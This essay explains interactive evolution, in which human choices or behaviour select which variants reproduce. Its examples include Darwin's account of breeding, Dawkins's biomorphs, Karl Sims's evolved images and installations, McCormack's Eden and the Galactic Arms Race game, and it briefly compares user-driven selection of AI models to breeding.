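# Interactive evolution with human selectors as a model of user-driven selection

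## Selection, breeding and evolution with a person in the loop

Interactive evolution is a family of computer methods in which a program makes variants of something, such as a picture, a melody or the shape of a car, and a person's choices or behaviour determine which variants become the parents of the next batch. It belongs to evolutionary computation, the branch of computing that borrows reproduction, variation and selection from biology to search for good designs. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on the method and traced the research of the 1990s back to the insect-like figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins bred on a screen in 1986. Farmers and gardeners had been doing much the same with living things for thousands of years. Both practices raise the question of what a population becomes when people choose which variants reproduce.

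When people choose which members of a population reproduce, the traits they choose become more common. This doesn't settle what happens to traits nobody looks at, or what happens when the selectors have no plan.

### The basic terms, in a population of ten

A program might show ten drawings of a flower on a screen, one with four petals, five with five, three with six and one with seven. These differences are variation. The program draws each flower from a short list of numbers, one of which sets the number of petals. The drawings have heredity because the program copies this list when it makes offspring, so a seven-petalled flower tends to have seven-petalled offspring. Selection occurs when some drawings leave more offspring than others because of how they look.

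The biologist Richard Lewontin based the theory of evolution by natural selection on these three principles, and philosophers have since raised various objections to his wording (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Selection*). One objection is that selection need not change a population. Once nearly all the flowers have five petals, a viewer who keeps picking five-petalled ones is selecting in every round but keeping the population as it is.

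The list of numbers is the flower's genotype, and the flower on the screen is its phenotype. In *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*, Dietrich and DiMarco (2026) explain that in biology the genotype is a type of hereditary make-up and the phenotype is a set of characteristics such as size and shape. A selector sees the phenotype rather than the genotype that offspring inherit. Wilhelm Johannsen, the Danish plant physiologist who coined both words in 1909, worked on beans, and bean breeders knew the problem this causes. If they bred only from the plants with the largest beans in a mixed population, the average bean might be slightly larger in the next generation and then shrink back as the offspring mated at random.

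Biologists usually define fitness by measurable reproductive rates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so they calculate it after organisms reproduce. In evolutionary computation, fitness more often means a score assigned beforehand that determines which candidates reproduce. Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, has taken fitness from three sources. An experimenter can write a score into the program, such as the distance a simulated creature walks. In interactive evolution, a person looks at the variants and chooses among them. Fitness can also be simply success at copying, as with the self-replicating computer programs that Ray (1996) describes in *Tierra*.

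Suppose now that the viewer picks the seven-petalled flower and one of the six-petalled ones, and the program makes five copies of each. The average rises from 5.4 petals to 6.5. An equation by the geneticist George Price splits such a change into two parts. For a population of constant size it reads:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × *δ*)

Here *z* is a parent's petal number, *w* is its number of offspring, and *δ* is the average difference between those offspring and the parent. The first term, the covariance, is the usual measure of selection, and in the example it is 1.1 petals. The second term is the contribution of imperfect copying, which is zero when the copies are exact. If the program occasionally adds or drops a petal, an eight-petalled flower may appear in the second batch even though the first had none. Repeated selection can therefore move a population well outside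 its original range.

If a blindfolded viewer had happened to point at the same two flowers, the arithmetic would be the same, but the change would be random drift, which is change through chance in who reproduces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* entry describes the philosopher Roberta Millstein's account, which distinguishes drift from selection by cause, regardless of outcome. On her account, heritable differences affect who reproduces under selection but not under drift.

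Small populations drift more. If one of ten flowers has a red centre and each of ten offspring copies a parent at random, the chance of losing the red centre in a single generation is about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). If ten of a hundred flowers have red centres and there are a hundred offspring, the chance is below 3 in 100,000. A person selecting for something else can eliminate such a trait more often than random copying does. Someone who picks two parents out of ten for their petal number, ignoring centre colour, will discard the red-centred flower 80% of the time if the two traits are unrelated. The other 20% of the time, half of the next batch will have red centres even though the person didn't select for them.

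### Breeding with and without an aim

Charles Darwin began his case for evolution in *The Origin of Species* (1859) with domestic animals and plants. He attributed the breeder's power to accumulation: "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up in certain directions useful to him." Each variation could be tiny, and Darwin admitted that he had tried and failed to see some of the differences that good breeders used.

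Darwin distinguished methodical selection from unconscious selection. In methodical selection, the breeder chooses parents to produce a strain better than any in the country. Sir John Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in a pigeon in three years, but would need six for the head and beak. In unconscious selection, the breeder has no such goal. A man who keeps pointers, for example, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of his own, with no wish to alter the breed. Darwin did not doubt that this practice would alter the breed over centuries, and unconscious selection was the more important kind for his argument.

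Darwin defined methodical and unconscious selection more briefly in a later book, *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), in the chapter *Selection by Man*. Methodical selection follows "some predetermined standard", while unconscious selection results from people naturally preserving the animals they value most and destroying the ones they value less. He added that the two blend into each other, because anyone who keeps a fine animal will generally breed from it, hoping for similar offspring.

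Darwin's evidence for unconscious selection was historical and a little uneven. English pointers had changed greatly within a century, but Darwin himself reported the belief that crosses with foxhounds had caused most of the change. His best case came from the agricultural writer William Youatt. Two owners, Buckley and Burgess, had each bred Leicester sheep from Robert Bakewell's stock for more than fifty years without crossing in other sheep, and their flocks had come to look like different varieties. Neither man could have expected this or even wished for it. Darwin attributed the difference to selection, but he had no worked-out idea of drift, and two closed flocks would have grown apart to some extent by chance alone. The sheep are therefore good evidence that breeds change without a plan, but weaker evidence that selection was the cause.

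Darwin also saw that this process fits a breed to people's "use or fancy" and not to the animal's own good. He wrote that people can hardly select traits they cannot see from outside, and that they rarely care about what is inside. Selecting visible traits still changes others, because the parts of an animal vary together. Pigeons with short beaks have small feet, so a fancier who breeds for short beaks also gets small feet. The first person to select a trait also doesn't know where selection will lead. Darwin guessed that the ancestor of all fantail pigeons had perhaps fourteen somewhat spread tail feathers, and that whoever first favoured a bird with a slightly larger tail "never dreamed" what its descendants would become.

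The number of animals also mattered, because useful variations are rare and a small flock offers few of them to choose from. Darwin quoted an observer who said that the sheep in parts of Yorkshire could never be improved because they mostly belonged to poor people and were kept in small lots.

### The interactive loop

Populations in interactive evolution on a computer are normally small. Eiben and Smith (2015), in *Interactive Evolutionary Algorithms*, also start from farm breeding. They list five parts that an interactive design system needs, which form a loop in use: a definition of the objects to evolve, a genotype to represent them, a decoder that turns genotypes into objects, a way for the user to select, and an algorithm that runs the search.

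1. The program generates a first population, commonly by filling the genotypes with random numbers.
2. It decodes the genotypes and displays the results, side by side if they are pictures, one after another if they are sounds.
3. The person chooses. The choice may be direct, when the person points to the parents, or indirect, when the person marks or ranks the variants and a rule in the program converts the marks into parents.
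4. The program copies the parents' genotypes with changes. Mutation alters a number at random, so that six petals become seven. Crossover takes some numbers from one parent and the rest from another, so that an offspring may combine the petals of one flower with the stem of a second.
5. The offspring appear on the screen and the person chooses again, until the result is good enough or patience runs out.

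In the artist Karl Sims's picture-breeding system, as Ray (1996) describes it, the screen shows twenty images and the user picks one or two to be parents. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm can score thousands of candidates without help, but people tire, and Takagi put the practical limit for an interactive search at ten or twenty generations. With so few parents, chance strongly affects which traits survive among those the user is not attending to. If a trait appears in one image out of twenty and has no bearing on the choice of two parents, it has a 90% chance of being lost after one round.

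### What the person is judging

Takagi gave two definitions of interactive evolutionary computation. Under the narrow definition, an evolutionary algorithm optimises a system using a person's subjective evaluations of the system's output as fitness values. The broad definition covers any evolutionary algorithm that optimises a system with an interactive interface between human and machine. For example, Eiben and Smith describe planners who inspect a promising timetable, swap events by hand and return it to the population. If a written formula still determines the fitness values, this process is interactive only in the broad sense.

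Takagi's survey and Pei and Takagi's *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2018) both use the narrow sense of the term, in which a real person replaces the fitness function. The person's evaluation can be very coarse. In the simplest form, called simulated breeding, the person either selects a candidate or does not.

Takagi also modeled human evaluation using two spaces. Each point in the first is one setting of the program's numbers, and each point in the second, the psychological space, is an impression, such as how gloomy or cheerful an image feels. The user has a target in the psychological space and judges each output by its distance from that target, while the algorithm searches the first space for settings that shorten the distance. The fitness of a setting *x* is therefore −*d*(*φ*(*x*), *t*), where *φ*(*x*) is the impression that *x* makes, *t* is the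 target and *d* is the distance between them. Nobody knows how to write down *φ* for a human being, but the method doesn't need it because the person reports something like *d* directly.

Outputs that the user cannot tell apart are equally good, so the best solution is a region rather than a point. Takagi regarded a wide region as desirable. A carmaker looking for the next Toyota Camry wants several designs that give the same impression, whereas a witness helping to compose a suspect's face wants exactly one.

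Human judgements also fluctuate. Takagi cited simulations, based on measured fluctuations in people's ratings, in which this did little harm to the search. Those results concern error around a fixed target, but the target itself may move. Eiben and Smith point out that people's expectations rise as better variants appear, so a design that seems average early in a run may seem substandard later. Pei and Takagi similarly treat ratings as relative, because users give them by comparing the variants on display. Ray called the criteria of Sims's users whimsical because they change with each new screen of images. The variants shown thus change the criteria used to select among them, and this change does not average out as error does.

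The idea that a selector has a target in mind fits Darwin's methodical breeder best and fits the pointer owner less well, since he keeps the best dogs he has and has no further aim.

Most people who use AI models are in the same position as the pointer owner. They prefer one answer to another, or keep using one model and drop the next, and developers draw on these choices when they decide what to train, release and keep. This process provides variation and a form of selection, so the comparison with breeding depends largely on whether anything functions as heredity when one model succeeds another.

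## Dawkins's biomorphs and Sims's evolved pictures

Richard Dawkins wrote his biomorph program to show what selection can build when each round starts from the winner of the previous one. He called this process cumulative selection, to distinguish it from single-step selection, in which every attempt starts afresh. He described the program in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), a popular defence of Darwin's theory.

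He first illustrated the difference with a sentence from *Hamlet*. A program that types 28 characters at random, using the 26 letters and a space, has one chance in 27²⁸ (about 10⁴⁰) of producing METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Another program copied a random string many times with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the sentence, and repeated the process with that copy. In three runs it reached the sentence after 43, 64 and 41 generations. Dawkins thought this model was misleading in one respect, because evolution has no distant target. In his next program he dropped the target and let a person choose.

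### Nine genes and a branching rule

A biomorph is a line drawing made by a recursive rule, one that is applied again to its own results. The program draws a vertical line, splits it into two branches, and keeps splitting each new branch in the same way. Nine genes, each a whole number such as 4 or −7, adjust the rule. Some affect the angles and lengths of the branches, and the ninth sets how many times the branching repeats. Each extra round roughly doubles the number of lines, so changing the ninth gene by one can alter the picture a good deal.

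Dawkins used separate procedures to copy genes and draw bodies. The copying procedure gives a child its parent's nine genes, which are numbers, after adding or subtracting one from a randomly chosen gene. The drawing procedure turns the child's genes into a picture, and nothing passes back from the picture to the genes. The person looks at a litter of children and picks one to be the only parent of the next litter. Every child is a mutant, whereas in nature a given gene often has less than one chance in a million of mutating. Dawkins set the rate this high because people don't have the patience to wait a million generations.

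Each of a biomorph's nine genes can move up or down, so it has 9 × 2 = 18 possible children. Dawkins counted 18 × 18 = 324 possible grandchildren, ignoring mutations that cancel out. But 324 is the number of routes, and different routes often lead to the same set of genes. For example, raising gene 1 and then gene 2 gives the same result as raising them in the opposite order. Without the duplicates and the 18 routes that lead back to the start, 162 different sets of genes lie exactly two steps away.

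Dawkins pictured every possible set of genes as a point in a nine-dimensional space, where the distance between two biomorphs is the number of mutations that separates them. If each gene can take any whole-number value from −9 to +9, the space holds 19 to the power 9, or 322,687,697,779, points. Dawkins gave the total as about half a trillion, but it is closer to a third of a trillion. Two of his favourite biomorphs, which he named the insect and the scorpion, are 30 mutations apart. A random leap from the insect would land on the scorpion about once in 323 billion tries, while a series of single mutations could reach it in 30 generations if each mutation brought it closer.

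The walk has this advantage only if something rewards the steps along the way. Dawkins compared this reward to a small coin received for every step in the right direction. In the biomorph program, the person provides the reward by preferring one child to its siblings.

### Insects found and lost

Dawkins began with a single dot, a biomorph that didn't branch because its ninth gene was set to zero. In the lineage he printed, the dot became a Y, its arms grew and curved, and by the tenth generation the figure looked like a section through a flower. After 29 generations he had creatures that looked like insects, although they had eight legs. He had hoped for willows, cedars and perhaps deer antlers, and wrote that nothing in his training as a biologist or his 20 years of programming had prepared him for what appeared. Later sessions produced fairy shrimps, Gothic windows and a passable caricature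 of an Oxford professor of logic.

His surprise needs some qualification because, although no one designed the insects, Dawkins had made them more likely. A few pages earlier, he explained that he had made all biomorphs symmetrical from left to right, partly to save genes and partly because he was "hoping to evolve animal-like shapes". The drawing rule therefore gave biomorphs a property of most animals before he selected any. Once he noticed a likeness to insects, he also began to breed from whichever child looked most like an insect.

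The first version of the program couldn't save genes. Dawkins could print pictures of the insects on his screen, but he had no way to read the nine numbers that made up their genes, and he lost the genes when he switched the computer off. He then changed the program to keep records and tried to breed the insects again. He knew the starting genes and had pictures of the whole line of ancestors, yet he went wrong several times before he found insects that satisfied him. The printed lineage is this reconstruction, and he never learned whether its insects were the same as the originals.

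Dawkins blamed the size of the space. The pictures were also a poor guide, because he couldn't see from them which gene had changed at each step. A shortage of the right mutants was probably a smaller obstacle. Accounts of how many offspring appeared on the screen differ, perhaps because the program had several versions. *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* (Bullock, 2006) gives nine, while an editor's note to Dawkins in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* gives fourteen. If each of fourteen offspring mutates independently, each of the 18 possible mutants appears in about 55% of litters, so a breeder who could recognise the right one would seldom wait long for it.

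A public contest, described in Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, gave some support to this explanation. Dawkins had come across a biomorph shaped like a chalice, named it the Holy Grail, and offered $1,000 to the first person who could send him its genes. He expected to keep the money, but six months later Thomas Reed, a software engineer in California, sent in the answer. Reed estimated that he had spent 40 hours on the search, 38 of them editing genes directly and watching how the picture changed. "There is no way I could have found it by breeding," he said. Near the end he spent hours on one wrong pixel, because every change that moved it also moved other parts of the drawing, much as the pigeon fanciers Darwin described got small feet when they bred for short beaks. Two more people solved the puzzle within weeks, also mainly by working on the genes.

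The three winners' experience is only anecdotal evidence, and nobody counted the people who tried and failed. Still, their experience matches Dawkins's own. Choosing by eye led him quickly to forms he liked, but it was a poor way to reach a particular form he already had in mind.

### What the drawing rule allows

Selection also can't reach a form that the drawing rule can't produce. Dawkins learned this when he wrote several similar programs that drew bodies by different rules. He found them "sadly impoverished", with lineages that ran into dead ends or degenerated however carefully he chose. He concluded that he had been lucky with the branching rule, which was his first attempt. He based this comparison on his own impressions as a breeder and gave no measurements.

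He then extended the branching rule. As Dawkins recalled, he raised the number of genes from nine to sixteen. The new genes controlled two features:

- **Segmentation.** One gene set the number of segments and another the distance between them, so that a whole biomorph of the old kind became one segment in a row. Further settings added a constant to a gene's value from one segment to the next, which let a body taper like a trilobite's.
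- **Symmetry.** Left-right symmetry became optional, and biomorphs could also have mirror symmetry from top to bottom, or in both directions at once.

Dawkins could still breed the old forms by keeping to one segment and left-right symmetry. The new genes let him breed flowers, butterflies and long jointed bodies for the first time.

He presented the idea at a Los Alamos workshop in 1987 and published it in 1989 as "The Evolution of Evolvability". Evolvability is how readily a lineage produces useful new variants. Dawkins argued that a segmented ancestor need not have survived better than its neighbours, but its descendants could vary in ways that theirs could not. He suggested that the first segmented animal arose by a single large mutation. An animal that can already grow one segment has the machinery to grow two, whereas an eye needs too much new machinery to arise that way. Lineages that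 were good at evolving would then outlast others over long periods, so evolvability itself would evolve.

The biomorphs show that a change in the drawing rule can greatly widen what a selector has to choose from, but they don't show evolvability evolving. Dawkins had to write the segmentation gene into the program by hand, so it didn't arise by mutation, and no lineages competed over it. A later program, Arthromorphs, which he wrote with the Apple programmer Ted Kaehler, partly met this objection by letting such large changes arise as mutations while the program ran.

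Even with sixteen genes, there were forms Dawkins couldn't breed. He tried to sign his name in biomorphs, breeding from anything that looked slightly like a letter. His N was almost perfect, but his D was poor. He thought a proper K was impossible without another gene, so he made one by borrowing an upright stroke from a different letter. No biomorph had the five-way symmetry of a starfish either. *Speciation* (2016), a paper on how species form, quotes his later remark that the program would have to be rewritten to produce it.

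A drawing rule also makes some forms far more common than others. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found differences of many orders of magnitude in how often random mutation produced different biomorphs, and the common ones tended to be simple. In their simulations of evolving populations, a moderately fit form that arose often could win over a fitter form that arose rarely. No person chose the forms in those simulations, so they don't measure what a human breeder would do. But a person can only pick from the offspring on the screen, and the same bias affects which forms appear there.

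The new genes changed both the variants available to Dawkins and the standard by which he chose among them. He noticed that radial symmetry tempted him to breed pleasing abstract designs, whereas he had previously tried to breed realistic animals.

### Pictures made from expressions

Many programmers wrote their own versions of the biomorphs, and Bullock credits the program with inspiring a line of computer art in which the artist selects from variations the machine produces. Karl Sims, then at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, extended the approach to get around its fixed set of genes. In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, Sims (1991) began with three-dimensional plants, using a method still close to Dawkins's. Each plant had 21 numbers as genes, which controlled how it branched and grew. In typical settings, each number had a 20% chance of changing when copied, so a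 child differed from its parent in about four genes on average, compared with exactly one in a biomorph.

The plants could also mate. In the method Sims used most, a child took each gene from one parent or the other with equal probability. Two parents that differ in all 21 genes can produce 2²¹, or about two million, different children this way, even without mutation. Acceptable plants usually took 5 to 20 generations to evolve.

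Sims saw the same limit that Dawkins had met. Mutation cannot add a twenty-second number to a genotype of 21 numbers or create a new rule of growth. For his pictures, Sims therefore replaced the list of numbers with a mathematical expression in the programming language Lisp, which puts the function before its inputs. For example, `(* X .3)` means X multiplied by 0.3.

To draw a picture, the computer evaluates the expression at each pixel's position, X across and Y up, to get that pixel's colour. The expression `X` alone gives a smooth change of brightness from one side to the other. If X is zero at the centre, `(abs X)`, which ignores minus signs, is dark in the middle and brighter toward both sides. Sims's functions included ordinary arithmetic, sines and cosines, random textures, and operations that blur or warp an image. Most of them take images and return images, so one function can work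 on the result of another, and an expression can grow into a tree of nested functions.

The program began with short random expressions. Some mutations only adjusted a number or a colour inside an expression, and one replaced any part of it with something new and random. Four others changed its structure:

| Mutation | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| A function becomes a different function | `(abs X)` | `(cos X)` |
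| A part becomes the input to a new function | `X` | `(* X .3)` |
| An input replaces the function around it | `(* X .3)` | `X` |
| One part becomes a copy of another | `(+ (abs X) (* Y .6))` | `(+ (abs (* Y .6)) (* Y .6))` |

The second of these mutations opens up the space of possible pictures, which a fixed list of genes would limit. It gives a picture that had no adjustable number one that later mutations can change. Dawkins had to stop and rewrite his program to add a gene, whereas Sims's program could do the equivalent between one screen and the next. The copying mutation is also a little like segmentation, since it reuses parts that already work.

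Sims described two ways to mate expressions. The first compares the two trees from the root and, wherever they differ, takes either parent's version. With `(* (abs X) (mod X Y))` and `(* (/ Y X) (* X -.7))` as parents, it can produce four expressions, two of which are the parents. The second cuts a random piece from one parent and puts it in a random place in the other. It can produce 61 expressions from the same parents, and it allows even very different expressions to mate.

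With populations of 20 to 40, interesting pictures often took 10 to 40 generations, which could take only several minutes. Users didn't need to understand why an expression produced its picture, and Sims remarked that they usually stopped trying. Some worked towards a goal, and others followed whatever looked interesting. Like Dawkins, Sims lost a good result before he could save its genes, and his paper lists one picture as "extinct".

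The space was still limited to pictures that some combination of Sims's functions could produce. Computing time was a tighter limit. Longer expressions took longer to draw, so the program estimated each new expression's computing time and threw out the slow ones before the user saw them. So the user's taste alone didn't decide which pictures reproduced. Sims also made mutations slightly more likely to shorten an expression than to lengthen it. Otherwise, expressions could have grown longer and slower without looking any better.

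### The eye as selector

Dawkins acknowledged the main weakness of biomorphs as evidence for natural selection, writing that the program is "strictly a model of artificial selection, not natural selection". A biomorph reproduces because a person happens to like it, whereas an animal's genes survive because the body carrying them survives. A review of the book in the London Review of Books made the same point but still found biomorphs useful for imagining Darwinian evolution. Bullock thought that Dawkins's two programs were powerful demonstrations but perhaps confused the question of what selects in nature. Biological selection has neither the taste of the biomorph breeder nor the target of the *Hamlet* program.

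A human breeder can also look ahead. Dawkins described his choices as "opportunistic, capricious and short-term" and said that he had aimed at a distant target only once, when he tried to recover the insects. This seems to conflict with his account of how he first bred them, and with his later attempts at the alphabet. In both cases he kept a faint likeness because he could imagine a better one. Natural selection can't favour a slightly insect-like shape for the good insect it may lead to. In Darwin's terms, Dawkins moved from unconscious to methodical selection as soon as he recognised the likeness.

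The biomorphs show that small random changes, selected over many generations, can add up to elaborate forms that nobody planned. Because a person chooses which forms breed, the biomorphs can't show that each small change would help an organism survive. Dawkins argued for that separately, using real organs as examples. Very poor eyesight, for instance, is still much better than none, and each slight improvement helps further.

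Other apparent lessons come from how Dawkins built the program. The reviewer wrote that biomorphs reveal evolution to be gradual and irreversible, but they evolve gradually because Dawkins allowed only one mutation at a time. Their evolution isn't strictly irreversible either, since any step up in a gene can be followed by a step down. Dawkins had trouble going back because he couldn't see the genes and each biomorph could change in so many other ways.

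Dawkins considered how to remove the human selector from the program. The computer could remember the qualities people had favoured and go on selecting for them, but he saw that this would bring the program no closer to nature. A better model would have biomorphs living among predators, prey and competitors, with their shapes affecting which of them died. The rules for which shapes were vulnerable would have to emerge from the simulation without the programmer writing them in. He suspected that this was beyond his skill and invited professional programmers to get in touch.

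His other idea was to let insects choose. He planned to put the computer in a shady part of his garden, displaying a range of coloured biomorphs. When a bee or butterfly bumped into one, the program would count it as a vote, and after enough votes it would breed from the favourite. Dawkins had high hopes that the insects would produce flowers, under what he called "exactly the same selection pressure" as had produced real ones. This claim was too strong, because most flowers also feed the insects that visit them, which a screen cannot do. He worried more that insects might see only the scanning lines on a video screen.

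Dawkins expected to know the answer by the time the book came out, but the appendix he added in 1991 gives no result. The plan would have kept selection by appearance but removed the breeder's foresight and replaced deliberate choice with a behavioural signal. Sims later had human visitors select pictures in *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993) by standing on sensors in front of the screens they preferred. Five choices among 16 pictures were enough to pick out one of more than a million paths. His later installation *Galápagos* also selected according to where visitors stood.

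## Selecting by attention and use instead of stated choice

Dawkins planned to count a bee's collision with a biomorph as a vote, although the bee would not have known it was voting. A designer can similarly record what people do and infer what they prefer.

A stated choice is a deliberate judgement, such as a click, a vote or a rating. According to *WebAL Comes of Age*, by Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues, an early web art project called International Interactive Genetic Art used the average of users' ratings as each image's fitness. A behavioural signal, by contrast, is something people do for their own reasons, such as staying in a room or using a tool, that a program counts as if it were a judgement.

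Selection by stated choice favours variants that seem better than their rivals at the moment of judging, and only people willing to judge have any influence. When a program counts behaviour instead, a variant reproduces if it causes more of the counted act, whatever the reason. In Price's equation, the count determines *w*, the number of offspring, so any heritable trait that goes with a high count will spread even if nobody likes it. Counting behaviour takes no effort from people and produces far more data, but it gives most weight to the people who do the counted act most.

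### Voting with the feet

Sims meant visitors to his two gallery installations to make a stated choice, although they chose by where they stood, which looks like behaviour. *Genetic Images* opened at the Centre Pompidou in Paris in 1993. A supercomputer with 32,768 processors drew 16 abstract images from evolving expressions and showed them on an arc of screens with floor sensors. Sims asked visitors to pick the most interesting images, and the program removed the rest. It filled the empty screens with altered copies of the survivors, or with combinations of them if visitors had picked more than one.

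The program also saved images that visitors had chosen several times. Sims wrote in the Ars Electronica festival catalogue that later visitors could recall these favourites and continue from where people had stopped on previous days. They could also mate the best images from separate runs, or start again from simple random ones.

*Galápagos* (Sims, 1997) replaced the still images with animated three-dimensional creatures. The installation ran at the InterCommunication Center in Tokyo from 1997 to 2000, with twelve computers and twelve screens. In *Art by Natural Selection* (1997), the curator George Fifield described creatures that throbbed and moved to and fro, very simple at first and more complex as the generations passed. When a visitor stepped on a footpad, the other creatures faded and small bubbles spread from the survivor to the blank screens, where they grew into its mutated offspring.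 If two visitors stood on two pads, the next generation mixed the genes of both chosen creatures.

When *Galápagos* came to Massachusetts, the instructions in the DeCordova Museum's *Decordova Exhibit* (1999) told visitors to step in front of the "most intriguing or aesthetically satisfying" creature and advised that no more than three people select at once. Each chosen creature kept its screen, so one survivor left eleven screens for offspring and three left nine. If twelve people had each stood in front of a different screen, nothing would have changed. Disagreement could also slow evolution in a way the instructions did not mention. If one visitor picked the spikiest creature and another the smoothest, the average spikiness of the next generation might hardly change.

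Two more sensors stood to one side. "Previous" brought back creatures from past generations, and "Start Over" began a new run with simple random ones. A visitor could therefore undo a choice, whereas Dawkins had been unable to recover his first insects.

The pads worked much like mouse buttons. The instructions explained what a step would do, and visitors saw the result on the other screens. If someone stepped on a pad by accident, the program would still breed from the creature in front of it, but that would be a mistake in recording a choice. A visitor who stands near a screen without knowing that a sensor is counting hasn't made a choice about reproduction, so the sensor has no choice to record.

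### Creatures that feed on an audience

The Australian artist and programmer Jon McCormack designed *Eden* so that visitors wouldn't have to choose anything. In *Evolving for the Audience*, he objected that explicit selection is slow, keeps populations small and takes over the experience of the artwork, because visitors have to keep comparing variants.

*Eden* filled a dark room with sound and projected images onto two translucent screens that crossed to form an X. The images showed a simulated world divided into cells, with rocks, a plant-like food called biomass, and creatures that could move, eat, hit, mate and sing. Every action used energy, and a creature that ran out died. A table of rules linked what a creature sensed to what it did. The program strengthened a creature's recently used rules when its health and energy rose, and weakened them when its health and energy fell. Offspring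 received the strongest rules of both parents, with crossover and mutation, so they inherited some of what their parents had learned.

Infrared sensors connected this world to the room. They detected visitors in two ways:

- **Presence.** Biomass grew faster near the places where people stood. It grew very little where there was nobody.
- **Movement.** The more people moved about, the higher the mutation rate of the creatures' rules.

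The program contained no fitness score. McCormack assumed that people stay near things that interest them and walk around when they are looking for something better. A creature that sang a varied song might keep a listener nearby, and the listener's presence would make food grow, so the creature would be more likely to survive and mate. If nothing interested people, their movement would raise the mutation rate and bring new rules into the population.

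Visitors in *Eden* therefore influenced which creatures reproduced without picking any of them. McCormack reported that many did not know the work was sensing them or that it contained a learning system. They had less control over selection than Darwin's owner of pointers, who decided which dogs to keep.

The link between singing and having more offspring was also indirect. A visitor had to hear the song and stay because of it, long enough for food to grow. The singer then had to eat that food before others did, and a silent neighbour could benefit without spending energy on singing. Creatures could also do well by needing less food. McCormack describes on his website how some evolved to hibernate through the simulated winter, which saved energy but did not entertain visitors.

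The signal failed most clearly when the gallery closed. An empty room was supposed to mean that the creatures had bored people, so food stopped growing at night and the whole population died. McCormack then made the software compensate for opening hours. He acknowledged that people might leave for other reasons during the day too, and wrote in a footnote that the supposed link between interest and length of stay rested largely on anecdotal evidence and intuition.

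Without the link to the audience, creatures generally used sound only in particular circumstances, such as finding mates. McCormack reported a marked increase in sound with the link, and when he analysed the creatures' rules he found that they had evolved to use it for more than mating. He did not give the number of runs, counts of sounds or any statistics. He explained that he had not been able to test the installation exhaustively because it took considerable effort to set up, and that in a gallery the exhibition took priority over the experiment. *Evolving Sonic Ecosystems* (McCormack, 2003) and *The Evolution of Sonic Ecosystems* (McCormack, 2009) reported the increase again in almost the same words, without adding figures. The 2009 work added some stories about visitors, including a businessman who came every lunch hour for three weeks.

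On the project's website, McCormack (2000) made the stronger claim that the creatures in *eden* had on some occasions learnt to use sound to keep people in the space. To support this, he would have needed to show that visitors stayed longer when the creatures sang and that singers left more offspring because visitors stayed, but the papers report neither measurement.

The increase in sound could have other causes. Visitors brought more food, which could have supported a larger population with more mates to call. They also raised the mutation rate, so new rules, including rules for singing, would have appeared more often. McCormack could have tested these explanations by running the world on a recording of another day's visitors. Food and mutation would then have varied as they did with a real audience, but the creatures' songs could not have affected either. If the creatures had sung just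 as much, holding people's attention could not have been the cause.

### Weapons that reproduce when players fire them

When a player fires a weapon, the action is at least tied to one particular variant. Hastings, Guha and Stanley (2009), in *Automatic Content Generation in the Galactic Arms Race Video Game*, used firing as the selection signal in an online space combat game. They did not want to ask players for their opinions because constant questions would spoil the game.

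Each weapon sprays particles in its own pattern, controlled by a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). This small network of mathematical functions calculates an output from a position, as Sims's expressions do. In every frame of the animation, it takes a particle's position relative to the ship and returns the particle's velocity and colour. All the evolved weapons fire bursts of the same number and strength, so evolution changes the pattern but not the power. For example, a wide, slow spray can block enemy fire, while a narrow, fast one can hit distant targets.

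A ship carries three weapons. The program selects among them and makes new ones as follows:

1. When a player fires a weapon, its fitness rises at a constant rate, and the fitness of the other two weapons on the ship falls at the same rate. Fitness can't go below 1 or above 1,000.
2. When a player destroys an enemy station or one of the larger enemies, the program creates a new weapon. It has an 80% chance of being the mutated offspring of a weapon that a player currently holds. There is a 10% chance that it comes from a pool the developers bred in advance, and a 10% chance that it is random.
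3. The new weapon appears in space with a small preview of its spray. It can reproduce only after a player picks it up, and a player with three weapons must drop one to take it.

A held weapon's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. If a lone player's weapons have fitness 600, 300 and 100, the next weapon has a 48% chance of descending from the first, 24% from the second and 8% from the third. In online games, all players' weapons compete in this way. The program doesn't use crossover. New players start with weapons that shoot in a straight line. These can't reproduce, so if the program selects one as a parent, it releases a weapon from the developers' pool instead.

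Lowering the fitness of weapons that aren't fired rewards a player's favourite weapon more than it rewards useful ones. If each shot adds one point to the fired weapon and subtracts one from the others, a weapon gains fitness only when it accounts for more than half of the player's shots. A player who fires three good weapons equally, each suited to a different kind of fight, will push all three towards the minimum.

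Hastings and colleagues knew that some weapons need more shots than others, and wrote that the falling fitness of unused weapons would stop the weapons that need more shots from taking over. This seems doubtful. Suppose a player destroys one enemy with 10 shots from an efficient weapon and another with 30 shots from a wasteful one. If each shot adds one point to the weapon fired and takes one from the other, the wasteful weapon ends up 20 points higher and the efficient one 20 points lower. If the player continues like this, the wasteful weapon will reach the maximum fitness and the efficient one the minimum. The fitness cap of 1,000 does prevent people who play all day from raising their weapons' fitness without limit.

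The official server opened on 2 June 2009. By 30 July, 1,007 player accounts had generated 379,081 weapons and fired about 23.7 million shots. Players picked up 35% of the weapons they were offered. An average weapon had 16 generations behind it and the longest lineage had 98, compared with the ten or twenty that Takagi considered practical when people judge every generation. Some popular weapons were new even to the developers, including "wallmakers", which put a wall of particles in front of the ship, and "tunnelmakers", which laid a line of particles along each side. The popularity of different weapon styles rose and fell over time.

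The starter weapons served as a control. They accounted for only about 1.6% of kills and 4% of the weapons held by players above level 50, although the game paid players to exchange evolved weapons for starters. Hastings and colleagues concluded that players preferred evolved weapons. The figures support this, but they don't show how much breeding from the most-fired weapons contributed. At least one new weapon in five came from the developers or from a random generator. Each account encountered about 376 new weapons on average, and a player who kept the best few would probably find something better than a straight shot even if firing had no effect on which weapons were bred. To separate these effects, the researchers proposed a future experiment in which some players would receive only random weapons and all players would rate what they found.

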